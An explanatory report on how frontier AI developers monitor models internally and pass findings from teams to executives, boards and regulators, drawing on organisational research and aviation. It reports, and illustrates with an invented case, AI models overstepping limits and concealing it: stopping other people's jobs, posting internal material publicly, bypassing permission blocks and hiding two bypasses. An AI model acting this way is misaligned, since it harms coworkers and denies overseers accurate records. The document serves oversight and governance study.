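# Internal monitoring and reporting at frontier AI developers

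## What a frontier developer needs to know about its own work

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Internal monitoring and reporting are how such a company finds out what its models and staff are doing and tells the people who need to act. Banks, airlines and drug makers have similar systems, but a frontier developer's task is harder because its product keeps changing while people are still studying it, and because the company uses the product on its own systems before anyone understands it well.

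Written rules for internal monitoring and reporting are recent. Anthropic published the first safety framework for frontier models in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the governance research group GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them. Much of the public evidence about how the reporting works day to day consists of developers' accounts of themselves, so the faults it shows best are those the developers found and chose to publish.

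### From training run to release

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. In post-training, the developer shapes it into a usable assistant, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens behavior that scores well. The developer saves and tests snapshots, which are copies of the model at particular points in training. The developer may also keep a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, so that testers can see what the model can do when it does not refuse. A test result for one snapshot may not hold for the next.

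At some point staff start using the model in their own work. Internal use means use of a model by the company that built it, whether or not the company has released it. It may go on for weeks or months before a release, partly because testing and correction take time and real work reveals faults that staged tests miss, and partly because the model is useful. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists uses in research, model training, security and safeguards, some of them with little human involvement.

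Mythos Preview is a useful case because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and test results, describes what happened in detail. Staff could previously use a snapshot of a model as soon as the tests run during training looked good enough. This time, early signs in training suggested a large jump in capability, and Anthropic was worried enough to keep the first usable version away from its agentic tools, the software through which a model carries out long tasks by itself, for 24 hours. During that time, specialists in alignment (whether a model acts as its makers intend), interpretability (what happens inside it) and security ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. For example, they replayed a week of real prompts from internal coding work and tried to get the model to steal its own weights, the files of numbers that make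 it up. Research leaders reviewed a single recommendation compiled from the findings, and the model went into internal use on 24 February 2026.

The review found no coherent misaligned goals, but it missed the behaviour that turned out to matter most. During internal use, Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single evaluation job, it stopped every similar job on the server, including other people's. Another version posted internal technical material on a public web page. Anthropic conceded that it had not known how much risk these versions posed when it first started using them. It explained that the automated tests could not imitate very long working sessions, a small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of a whole company's use, and a one-day deadline drew attention to the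 most blatant failures.

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, and gave access only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Until that day, the most capable model in its published risk report was Claude Opus 4.6. Anyone outside the company who relied on the published documents was one model behind, and the increase in capability between the two models was unusually large.

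Six weeks is not long by past standards. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, give roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 and three weeks for GPT-5, but the GPT-5 figure covers only an outside tester's access, so OpenAI may well have been using the model for longer. They also expect companies to grow reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, since a release would help competitors too. Some models may never be released. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2" that it has no plans to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). A model like that has no launch to trigger a final round of checks, so the company has to rely more on its own monitoring.

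### Who has to decide what

People in different jobs need different things from the same facts. The division below is typical, though it varies by company.

| Who | What they must decide | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Research teams | Which experiments and training changes to keep | Whether the last change helped, and any odd behaviour that came with it |
| Safety and evaluation teams | Whether the evidence supports moving to the next stage | Results by snapshot, test conditions, records of real use |
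| Security | What models and staff may reach, and when to cut them off | Access records and attempts to get round a block |
| Legal | Whether a finding creates a duty to tell someone, and by when | What happened, when the company learned of it, what it has promised |
| Executives | Whether to use, delay, restrict or release a model | The remaining risk, the experts' disagreements, the cost of waiting |
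| Board | Whether to trust the executives' judgement or overrule it | The decisions taken, the reasons, and any reports of broken rules |
| Regulators | Whether the company is meeting its legal duties | A dated account that they can check |

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, subject experts assess the risks and draft a risk report. Colleagues criticise the draft, looking for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy, receive both the draft and the criticism and make the decision. They then send the decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body that can demand an outside review.

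So the board ordinarily learns of the decision after the executives have made it. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. Employees who think the company is breaking its policy can raise the concern separately and choose who receives it, and the board gets a quarterly update on what they submit.

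The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a broadly similar requirement. Companies that sign it must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and assuring risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Assigning these responsibilities establishes who should receive a finding, but it doesn't guarantee that the finding reaches them, which is harder to achieve.

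### The working vocabulary

Monitoring means continually collecting and reviewing records of what models and people do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that general risk-management standards treat monitoring, recording and reporting as activities that run through every stage from planning to mitigation. One form of monitoring at Anthropic is an automated system that reads transcripts of internal use after the event. A monitoring system's coverage is the share of relevant activity it examines.

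An indicator is a measured quantity that serves as evidence of progress or risk. One example is the rate at which Mythos Preview tried to get around a restriction, which Anthropic put at under 0.01% of monitored responses. This figure does not measure activity outside the monitoring system's coverage.

A threshold is a level of an indicator, fixed in advance, that triggers an action or a report. The clearest thresholds are numbers, but the important ones at frontier developers are often partly verbal. Anthropic will count its threshold for automated AI research as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It will do the same if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly trace back to such automation. Anthropic has to use judgment here because this can't be measured directly. It concluded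 that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but said it was less confident of this than for any earlier model.

A report is an account that one person or team gives to another who needs it, whether a two-line message or a long document. Some reports are meant to help people do the work better, and others to show someone in authority whether the company has met a rule. Two formal types are common in this field. A risk report sets out a developer's evidence about risk, its safeguards and its judgement of the remaining risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

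Escalation means passing a concern to someone with more authority to act on it. Assurance is an independent check of whether controls work and whether reports about them are accurate. Anthropic's policy includes a roughly annual third-party review of whether the company followed its main procedures. The review does not cover whether the results were good, so the assurance it provides is limited.

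### How a failed test can disappear

In an invented case, an evaluation engineer gives a new model snapshot 2,000 coding tasks, each of which needs a file that the model has no permission to open. The model should stop and ask. Her team has agreed in advance that if the model gets around the restriction more than twice, they will delay the snapshot's wider internal use until someone has investigated. On Tuesday evening she counts nine such cases, and wider use is due to begin on Thursday morning.

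Her first thought is that the test is broken, which is sensible because tests often are. In four of the nine runs, the permissions do look wrongly set. If she fixes the set-up and records nothing, the finding is lost at the first step, and nobody above her can ask about it.

Suppose she does tell her team lead. He wants a rerun before he alarms anyone, and the rerun takes a day. By then training has produced a newer snapshot, so he suggests testing that one instead. Each request is reasonable on its own, but together they delay the report past Thursday, when several hundred colleagues start using the snapshot that failed.

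Or suppose he writes it up on Wednesday. His summary reads, "Attempts to bypass restrictions remain rare, at under 0.5%, and are less frequent than in the previous model." This is all true, but he has left out the agreed limit of 0.1% and the fact that the model hid what it had done in two of the runs. The comparison with the previous model softens the result further. Anthropic met this problem in practice with Mythos Preview. Every version looked safer than Opus 4.6 on tests of inclination alone, but the danger came from the new model's capabilities and the freedom that staff gave it.

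The summary goes to the safety team's channel. The security staff, who know that the company's internal network relies on the same kind of permission block, do not read that channel. On Wednesday night a coordinator merges a dozen such summaries into one recommendation to proceed, with the nine break-ins listed under "minor issues". Wording can change by accident at this stage. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for two later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because the executive summary gave the alignment risk as "low" where the body had "very low". That error overstated the risk, but one that understated it would be just as easy to make and harder to notice.

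The executive has twenty minutes, reads the recommendation and approves it. Nobody has lied to her, but to decide properly she needed the count, the limit, the two concealed cases and the doubt about the test set-up, all of which were available on Tuesday evening.

### Three questions

A developer needs to know from its monitoring and reporting whether its work is advancing, whether that work is becoming more dangerous, and whether the company is keeping its rules. A good answer to one of these questions can't substitute for answers to the others, as the case of Mythos Preview shows.

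The model's gains were clearly above the previous trend, but their cause was harder to establish. Anthropic attributed them to something other than AI speeding up its own research, and that judgement is directly relevant to how soon the next model will arrive.

Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, but said it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients up far more dangerous routes. An indicator of good behaviour could therefore improve while the risk rose. In April, Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low, though higher than for earlier models. By August, it had raised its rating for high-stakes settings to low, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

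Whether a developer is following its own rules is a separate question from whether it should release a model. Anthropic stated that its decision to withhold Mythos Preview from general release did not stem from its scaling policy. Executives who had checked only whether they were complying with the policy would have found no reason in it to withhold the model.

A developer also needs to check whether it is following its own rules. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, in October 2024, it found that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the effect on safety minimal and concluded that it needed a better process for tracking its compliance. The risk report of August 2026 disclosed a much larger lapse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with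 its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company left the bioweapon filters off for eleven months.

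## Separating performance feedback from compliance reporting

A count of failed tests is performance feedback when the evaluation team and its managers use it to improve their work, and compliance reporting when an executive or regulator uses it to judge whether the company has followed a rule or kept a commitment. Both can draw on the same records, but the reports should look quite different.

For example, a developer might track the share of safety evaluations that fail to reproduce, meaning that a second team reruns an evaluation on the same model snapshot and gets a materially different result. If this happens often, decisions that rest on the evaluations are unreliable.

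| | Performance feedback | Compliance reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | What is going wrong, and how could we do better? | Did the company meet the rule or commitment? |
| Reader | The people doing the work and their managers | Executives, the board, regulators |
| Frequency | Whenever the work yields a usable result | On fixed dates, and at once if a result crosses a limit |
| Level of detail | High: each failure, with logs and guesses at the cause | The result, the limit, the method and any exceptions, with records to back them |
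| Standard of comparison | The team's past results and those of the best similar teams | A limit fixed in advance |
| Consequence of a bad result | The team looks for the cause and changes its work | Someone with authority decides whether to delay, restrict, correct, disclose or penalise |
| Tolerance for uncertainty | High: a hunch is worth sharing | Low: the author must support each conclusion and state any doubt |

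Public administration makes a related distinction. From the mid-1980s, governments began to hold public bodies to account for their results as well as for following rules. Van de Walle and Cornelissen (2014) point out in *Performance Reporting* that accountability for results needs clear goals, and accountability for process needs agreement on which processes are right. Frontier developers are short of both, since experts disagree about how safe is safe enough and test methods change with each generation of models.

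### How a disappointing result leads to change

The standard account of how organisations respond to their results comes from Richard Cyert and James March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). In their theory, managers aim for a result they regard as good enough, called the aspiration level, rather than the best possible result. They search for improvements when performance falls below that level. Greve (2003), in *Organizational Learning from Performance Feedback*, developed the theory and tested it on decisions such as research spending, new products and investment.

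One of his examples is General Motors, whose share of the US car market fell from 49% in 1980 to below 40% in 1987. It was still the world's largest car maker and made large profits, but its managers were used to doing better. They opened a joint plant with Toyota, bought stakes in Asian car makers and created a new brand, Saturn. They also spent heavily on automating factories, but this is weaker evidence for the theory because the programme started before the fall in market share became a serious problem.

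A firm usually starts looking for a solution close to the problem. According to *Performance Feedback Theory*, a short summary of the research, a firm that finds none there searches more widely and also considers lowering its aspiration. A team whose evaluations fail to reproduce might first check the evaluations that failed, then the software all its evaluations share. If neither check helps, it may decide that this many failures is normal.

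Organisations also tend to react too weakly to declining performance. Greve found that an improvement in performance often cuts the rate of organisational change considerably, while a deterioration of the same size barely raises it. Managers seem willing to believe that all is well until they have strong proof otherwise. A developer with a long run of good test results should therefore expect its staff to explain away the first bad one.

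Fear can discourage an organisation from trying something new when its results are poor. *Less Likely to Fail* (Audia and Greve, 2006) studied 11 Japanese shipbuilders between 1974 and 1995, using factory expansion as a measure of risk-taking. When returns fell further below the aspiration level, small firms expanded less, while large firms either did not react or expanded more. Audia and Greve's preferred explanation is that managers of small firms saw poor results as a step towards bankruptcy, while managers of large firms saw a gap they could close. The study did not test teams inside a company, but if the same holds for them, a team that expects one bad number to end its project will become cautious when it most needs to try something new. That would be a reason to keep the stakes of feedback low.

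### How an adapting target absorbs deterioration

Aspiration levels move. In Cyert and March's original rule, which Sinha, Bromiley and Joseph, in *Aspiration Adaptation*, set out alongside later versions, the new aspiration is a weighted average of the old aspiration, the organisation's latest performance and the performance of comparable organisations. The three weights add up to one. Greve's version for an organisation that looks only at its own history is simpler:

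A(t) = aA(t−1) + (1−a)P(t−1)

A is the aspiration, P is performance, t is the current period and t−1 is the one before. The weight a lies between 0 and 1. When a is close to 1, the organisation mostly keeps its old aspiration, and when a is close to 0, the latest result largely replaces it.

Suppose a team has been content with 10% of its evaluations failing to reproduce, this month's figure is 16%, and a is 0.7. The new aspiration is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 16%, or 11.8%. (Lower failure rates are better, so the team falls short when its result is above the aspiration.) If the figure stays at 16%, the team will see a shortfall of 4.2 percentage points next month, down from 6 this month, and 2.9 the month after. After six updates the shortfall is 0.7 points, and the team may well feel that it has nearly solved the problem, although the failure rate has not changed.

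Slow deterioration is worse, because the shortfall may never become large enough to worry anyone. Suppose the failure rate starts at 10% and rises by one point a month. Each month, the gap between result and aspiration keeps 70% of its previous size and gains one point, so it levels off at about 3.3 points, where the 30% it loses equals the one point it gains. A team that reacts only to gaps of four points or more will never react, even though its failure rate will reach 34% after two years. More generally, if performance worsens by d each period and the gap keeps a fraction a of its previous size, the gap settles at d/(1−a).

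With a compliance limit fixed at 15%, the same team would be in breach from the sixth month until the failure rate came down. The company could raise the limit, but someone would have to propose the change, give a reason and sign it, whereas an aspiration can rise gradually without anyone deciding to raise it.

The drift may be faster than in this example. For shipbuilders, Audia and Greve found that the weight that best fitted the data was between 0.1 and 0.3, depending on the measure of returns. With a weight of 0.2, one bad month would raise the team's aspiration from 10% to 14.8%. There is also direct evidence that real targets move. *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization* (Mezias, Chen and Murphy, 2002) found that a firm's targets depended on its earlier targets and on how it had performed against them.

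The evidence for the exact formula is weaker. Sinha and colleagues compared four models using the sales goals of MBA students running simulated battery companies. The model that fitted best, ahead of Cyert and March's original rule, treated a firm's own history and its competitors' results as separate standards and allowed different reactions above and below them. The formula therefore helps explain how a target can fall after poor results, but a developer shouldn't use it to predict how quickly a particular team will lower its standards.

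Comparison with competitors may not stop the drift either. If every developer's evaluations become less reliable at the same time, each will look normal beside the others. In the invented case of the nine bypassed restrictions, the team lead's summary compared the new model with the previous one, which is a standard for performance feedback, and left out the agreed limit, which was the standard the compliance report needed.

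Adapting targets do have the advantage of becoming stricter as performance improves. If the failure rate falls to 4%, the aspiration falls from 10% to 8.2%, and a return to a 10% failure rate would then miss it. A fixed limit of 15% would place no further demands on the team.

Fixed limits also need enough data. Suppose the 16% came from rerunning 50 evaluations, eight of which failed to reproduce. If the true rate were still 10%, chance alone would produce eight or more failures about 12% of the time. A company that checked 50 evaluations every month would then have a nearly 80% chance of at least one false breach in a year. With 400 evaluations a month, a false breach would happen less than once in a thousand months. Eight failures out of 50 are enough reason for the team to discuss the problem, but they are weak evidence for telling a regulator that the company's testing has become unreliable.

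### When feedback improves work

*The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 effect sizes from studies with 23,663 observations in total. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 66th percentile. But in more than a third of cases, it made performance worse.

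In a later summary, Kluger and DeNisi reported that information about failure and information about success had similar effects on average, so whether the news was good or bad did not explain the difference. They proposed that feedback works less well the more it draws people's attention away from the task and towards themselves. For example, telling engineers that three evaluations failed because a permission was set wrongly keeps their attention on the permission, while ranking them by failure rate draws it to how they compare with their colleagues.

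The largest body of trials comes from health care, where "audit and feedback" means measuring what clinicians do, comparing it with a standard and showing them the result. The latest edition of Cochrane's review, *Audit and feedback* (2026), covers 292 randomised trials published up to June 2020. Most of the trials gave feedback to doctors, usually to change what they prescribed or which tests they ordered.

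In the 177 studies that directly compared feedback with no feedback, feedback increased the share of cases in which clinicians did what they were supposed to do by a median of 2.7 percentage points. The middle half of the results ranged from 0 to 8.6 points. When the reviewers weighted the studies by size, the average gain was 6.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.1 to 8.2. If 60 patients in 100 were getting the recommended treatment beforehand, feedback would typically raise that to between 63 and 66. This is a worthwhile gain for an inexpensive measure, but it would not fix a failing process. Many of the trials also combined feedback with training or reminders, so some of the gain may not be due to feedback.

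Cochrane's estimates of feedback's effect have shrunk. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?* reports a median of 7 points in the 2003 edition, and *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods* reports 4.3 points in a later edition of 140 trials. Newer trials may have tackled harder problems or compared feedback with better ordinary care, or the early results may have been lucky, but the medians alone aren't enough to tell which.

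For someone designing a feedback system, the differences between trials are more useful than the average. Cochrane found larger effects when:

- performance was poor to begin with, so there was room to improve;
- the figures covered the individual's own work instead of the team's;
- the comparison was with top performers or a benchmark;
- a respected colleague who already knew the recipient was involved;
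- the feedback was interactive, and came with help and a specific plan of action.

Comparing people with the average of all their peers made no clear difference, and neither did the number of indicators. To the reviewers' surprise, repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects, the opposite of what the earlier edition had found. These are mostly comparisons between different trials, so other differences between the trials may explain the results. For example, hospitals may repeat feedback when a problem is stubborn. A developer can't conclude from this that monthly feedback is worse than a single report, but it has no good reason to assume that more feedback is better.

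AI research teams do different and less repetitive work than hospital doctors, so the percentages won't apply to them, but the advice on design probably applies better. In the example, each engineer would see which of her own evaluations failed to reproduce, next to the figure for the most reliable team, and would go through them with a colleague she trusts. The two would settle on one or two changes to make. Comparison with the best team also gives her a standard that doesn't drop if her own results get worse.

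However, figures about named people are the most useful for learning and also the easiest for a manager to use against those people.

### Why one measure serves both uses badly

The American social scientist Donald Campbell wrote in 1976 that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely it is to distort the activity it is supposed to track. *Performance Principles for Regulators* (Moynihan, 2015) quotes this principle, now called Campbell's law.

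The law covers two kinds of damage. People can falsify the number, as some American teachers did when their pupils' test scores began to carry rewards. They can also report the number accurately but change their work to improve it, as when teachers concentrate on pupils just below the pass mark and neglect the others. Both could happen if executives started judging teams by the share of evaluations that fail to reproduce. A team could rerun an evaluation until the answers matched and record only the last attempt. It could also replace long, realistic evaluations, which are hard to reproduce, with short multiple-choice tests. That replacement would improve the indicator without any false reporting, but the company would know less about its models.

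Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 model of workers with several tasks explains the change in the work without assuming that anyone is dishonest. In the model, a worker divides her effort between a task her employer can measure and one it can't. She finds the job interesting enough to put in some effort for a fixed wage, and she finds effort on either task equally tiring. The fixed wage gives her no reason to favour either task, so she is willing to divide her effort as her employer asks.

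Now suppose the employer adds a bonus for measured output. The worker earns more for every hour she moves from the unmeasured task to the measured one, with no extra effort, so she moves all of them. If the employer needs both tasks done, it may do best to pay no bonus, even for output it can measure perfectly. The case for rewarding one task weakens as the tasks competing for the same time become harder to measure.

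The model depends on the tasks competing for time. If investigating odd results carefully also sped up evaluations, a bonus for completed evaluations would encourage both. A worker who cares about the unmeasured task for its own sake will also neglect it less than the model predicts, although Moynihan cites research showing that strong rewards can weaken this motivation.

*Functionality and feedback* (Greenhalgh, Dalkin and Gooding, 2017) describes a study of a scheme in England that paid family doctors for certain activities. Doran and colleagues followed 148 practices from 2000 to 2007, before and after the payments began, and compared 23 rewarded activities with 19 unrewarded ones. In the first year, some rewarded measurements, such as taking blood pressure, rose to as much as 38% above the level earlier trends predicted. The gains then levelled off, and by the third year only 14 of the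 23 rewarded activities were still significantly above trend. The unrewarded activities stayed on trend at first, but by 2006–7 they were significantly below it.

This is what Holmström and Milgrom's model would predict, though the decline was far from total. Doctors may also have become better at recording the work they were paid for, which would exaggerate the gains. The scheme did improve some care, and other evidence suggests that rewards strengthen the effect of publishing results. Greenhalgh and colleagues also describe an American comparison in which hospitals with bonuses and penalties improved by 2.6 to 4.1 points more than similar hospitals that only published their results. However, the hospitals in the bonus scheme had volunteered for it, so they may have been keener to improve anyway.

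Attaching consequences to a measure can work if the measure captures most of what matters. At a frontier developer it often won't, because much of the most valuable safety work consists of noticing things nobody had thought to measure. Greve points out a related conflict between using results to diagnose problems and using them as an incentive. The first use assumes that managers want to improve the organisation but don't know how, while the second assumes that they know how but need a reason to bother. These assumptions lead to conflicting advice about how to design the measure.

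A company needs compliance measures, but it doesn't have to use the team's working figures for them. The team can produce the feedback figure by choosing which evaluations to rerun, concentrating on the ones it distrusts. Someone outside the team can produce the compliance figure by drawing a random sample after the month has ended and rerunning it under a fixed definition. The team's figure should usually be worse because the team chose evaluations it expected to have problems. If the team's figure is much better than the one from the random sample, someone should find out why.

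### How aviation separates learning from enforcement

American aviation has kept learning from mistakes separate from enforcement for half a century. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, wants to hear about mistakes that nearly caused accidents. But it can also fine pilots or suspend their licences, so pilots have a good reason to keep quiet.

At first, the FAA tried to collect the reports itself. On an early form, it promised to take no disciplinary action over an incident reported within five days. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over receiving the reports, though the FAA still pays for the system. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA acts as a third party and accepts reports of actual or potential safety problems from pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and anyone else.

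A pilot who strays from her assigned altitude, for example, sends NASA a written account. NASA removes anything that might identify her or the other people involved, and analysts can use the account to look for weaknesses in the system. Reporting gives her two separate protections.

One covers the report. Under federal regulations, the FAA may not use it in any enforcement action, except for information about accidents and crimes, according to FAA's *Business Rules*. The other protection covers her. If the FAA finds out about the mistake in some other way, it may still investigate and find that she broke a rule, but it will waive the penalty if she meets certain conditions. CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* lists them:

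- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she lacked the competence to fly;
- the FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years;
- she can prove that she filed within ten days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association points out that the waiver remains available even if the FAA hears about the mistake before she files. So she has good reason to file promptly rather than wait to see whether anyone noticed.

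Confidentiality does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA warns people not to submit reports of either, and forwards any it receives with the names attached. Accident reports go to the National Transportation Safety Board, and reports of crimes go to the FAA and the Department of Justice. These limits exist partly because FAA officials complained in the 1970s that broader immunity was preventing them from enforcing the rules.

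Some airlines run similar schemes for their own staff, and these are closer to what an AI company might set up. Tyler Conklin, of the law firm Adams and Reese, explains that an employer in such a scheme can still investigate and discipline someone using evidence it obtained independently of the protected report, so an employee can't prevent investigation or discipline over an event just by reporting it first.

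Moynihan cites aviation's incident reporting as a good example of using indicators to find problems early, but it is a poor way to count them. Pilots choose whether to file, and the waiver of penalties gives them a reason to file when they think they have broken a rule. According to the FAA, less than 20% of reports enter the database. A rise in reports may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that pilots have become more willing to report, and an AI company that set up a similar system would face the same ambiguity. It would also lack an independent body like NASA to receive the reports. The people who receive them inside a company ultimately work for the executives whom the reports may embarrass.

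### Whether separation hides bad news

This last difference leads to the strongest objection to separating the two systems. If feedback stays with the team, a manager can, even in good faith, call anything embarrassing "learning" and keep it there. The team lead who wanted a rerun before alarming anyone could have sincerely described the nine bypassed restrictions as development data.

Sending everything to the top through a single system would not necessarily prevent this. US hospitals for military veterans reported their waiting times up the chain of command, and the figures were a main measure for judging regional health officials. Because of those consequences, hospitals misreported the figures, which made them worthless. Moynihan notes that auditors had warned for years that the figures looked suspicious, but nobody acted on the warnings. Eric Shinseki, the head of the Department of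 Veterans Affairs, resigned over the misreporting in 2014, although there was no evidence that he knew about it.

Overseers also don't always use the reports they receive. Van de Walle and Cornelissen review evidence that Canadian members of parliament did not read the Auditor General's reports in full, and that politicians often prefer talking to officials. In Britain, performance reports seem to have increased parliament's disadvantage against the government, which had more staff to interpret them. A board that received every team's working figures could likewise learn less about the company's problems than it would from a clear one-page summary.

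These cases show that people can hide bad news in a single system too, but they do not show that separate systems are safe. The objection holds wherever the manager responsible for a result also decides whether to report it outside the team. In aviation, NASA makes that decision under rules that everyone knows beforehand. A developer needs a written list of facts that teams must pass from performance feedback to compliance reporting, and someone outside each team's line of management who can check its records to confirm that it did so.

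| What the team learns | What must cross | What can stay with the team |
|---|---|---|
| A result is beyond a fixed limit | The count, sample size, limit, date and any doubt about the test | Theories about the cause |
| A model causes harm or gets past a safeguard | What happened, what it affected and when staff first knew | The name of anyone who made an honest mistake |
| A safeguard or monitor is not working | What stopped, since when, and how much activity went unchecked | Notes on the repair |
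| Someone deliberately broke a rule or concealed a result | The evidence, including names | Nothing relevant to the breach |
| An earlier report was wrong | The error, the correction and the decisions that relied on it | Discussion of how to avoid a repeat |
| The team has changed how it measures an indicator | The old and new definitions, with results under both where possible | Other definitions that the team considered |

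The last row is easy to overlook. If a team quietly loosens its definition of "reproduce", the failure rate can fall from 16% to 9% without triggering any limit. Changing a definition has the same effect as changing a limit, so it needs the same approval.

A team that doubts a result should say so in its report, but should still report it on time. In the running example, eight failures out of 50 exceed the 15% limit, though the team knows this could be due to chance. It should send the result the same day, marked as provisional, with a date for a larger rerun. If the rerun gives 10%, both results stay on the record. The team lead has to write a short message and accept a little embarrassment, but this process prevents anyone from hiding the first result by testing a newer snapshot instead.

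People will report bad news more readily if doing so leaves them better off than waiting. The FAA applies this principle to companies as well as pilots, forgoing civil penalties when a company detects its own violation, promptly discloses it and corrects it. A developer could promise its teams in advance that it won't penalize honest mistakes handled the same way, though the promise shouldn't cover deliberate breaches. Staff who don't trust their manager to pass on a result also need another way to report it.

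The team also needs to know which limits apply to its work, what the executives decided about its result, and why. If the engineer who reported the eight failures hears nothing for a month, she will probably be less willing to report the next test that looks odd.

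## Measuring progress in research and safety work

Developers now use AI in much of their own research. They need to know how much faster that research is going, because faster research leaves less time to test each model before the next one arrives. The answer depends heavily on what they measure. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that Anthropic staff polled about the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Both estimates could be right, since the first concerns individuals' work and the second the whole company's results.

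### Building a measure

A useful measure is designed to inform a specific decision. Suppose a developer is deciding whether its AI agents may launch small training runs without a researcher approving each one. Knowing the share of launches that agents get right would help a lot, while the question "How good are our agents?" is too vague to settle the matter.

The developer then has to define a launch and decide what makes one successful. It might count each request from a researcher as one launch, and call it successful if the run starts with the requested settings, stays within budget for the first hour and needs no correction from a person. Without the last condition, an agent that a researcher corrects three times would score the same as one that needs no help.

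A test of how well agents launch runs also needs a human baseline. If agents get 88% of launches right, that is discouraging if researchers get 97% right and encouraging if they get 80%. The developer should measure the researchers' success rate first, because later there may be nobody still launching runs by hand. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that most benchmarks of AI research skill have no human baseline, or only a score for what people achieve in 8 or 40 hours.

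The record should include every failure, including launches that an agent abandoned or that left no usable log. Each entry should give the failure's cause and cost, because one wrong setting that wastes $200,000 of computing matters more than twenty that make a launch fail immediately.

Finally, one named person should be responsible for the measure, preferably someone outside the team that builds the agents. She might review it after 300 launches or on 1 March, whichever comes first, using a decision rule she wrote at the start. With 300 launches, a measured success rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish it from 80% but not from 92%.

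The main measures of AI-driven research progress suit different decisions:

| Measure | Decision it can inform |
|---|---|
| Share of tasks that agents complete | Which work to delegate, and how closely to check it |
| Compute spent on experiments that AI designed | How much human review research plans need |
| Controlled comparison of people with and without AI | Whether a tool is worth its cost |
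| Staff survey | Where to investigate further |
| Overall rate of capability gain | How soon the next model's safeguards must be ready |

### Counting the tasks that agents complete

OpenAI has published two sets of figures on how its agents perform in real research work. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) examined sessions in which members of OpenAI's research organisation had given work to coding agents. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need for them and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded. It excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome, and its chart of success rates omitted any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

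Success rates generally rose between January and July, but the agents still needed a lot of help. Over the last six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* paper reported how often agents completed tasks on their own. Their estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Success varied widely by type of work. It was 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives rates of 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

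The breakdown by task is more useful than the overall success rate of 46% for deciding what to delegate. A developer might let agents watch training runs with a person on call, though the agents would still fail about one time in five. Agents succeed at 35% of launches, so someone would have to check every one.

The rise since March is harder to interpret. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of it may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. If monitoring grows from 30% to 60% of the work they receive, their overall success rate rises from 41% to 57% even though they have not improved. The overall rate can also understate improvement, since researchers who trust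 their agents may give them harder tasks. A developer can correct for this by calculating every month's rate with the same mix of tasks, much as statisticians adjust death rates for age.

Leaving uncertain outcomes out of a success rate can also mislead readers. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, agents succeed at 32 and fail at 38, and the classifier labels the other 30 uncertain. The reported rate would be 32 out of 70, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. A developer should report how many tasks it excluded. It should also have people regrade a random sample without seeing the classifier's labels, because the classifier may miss the same mistakes the agents missed.

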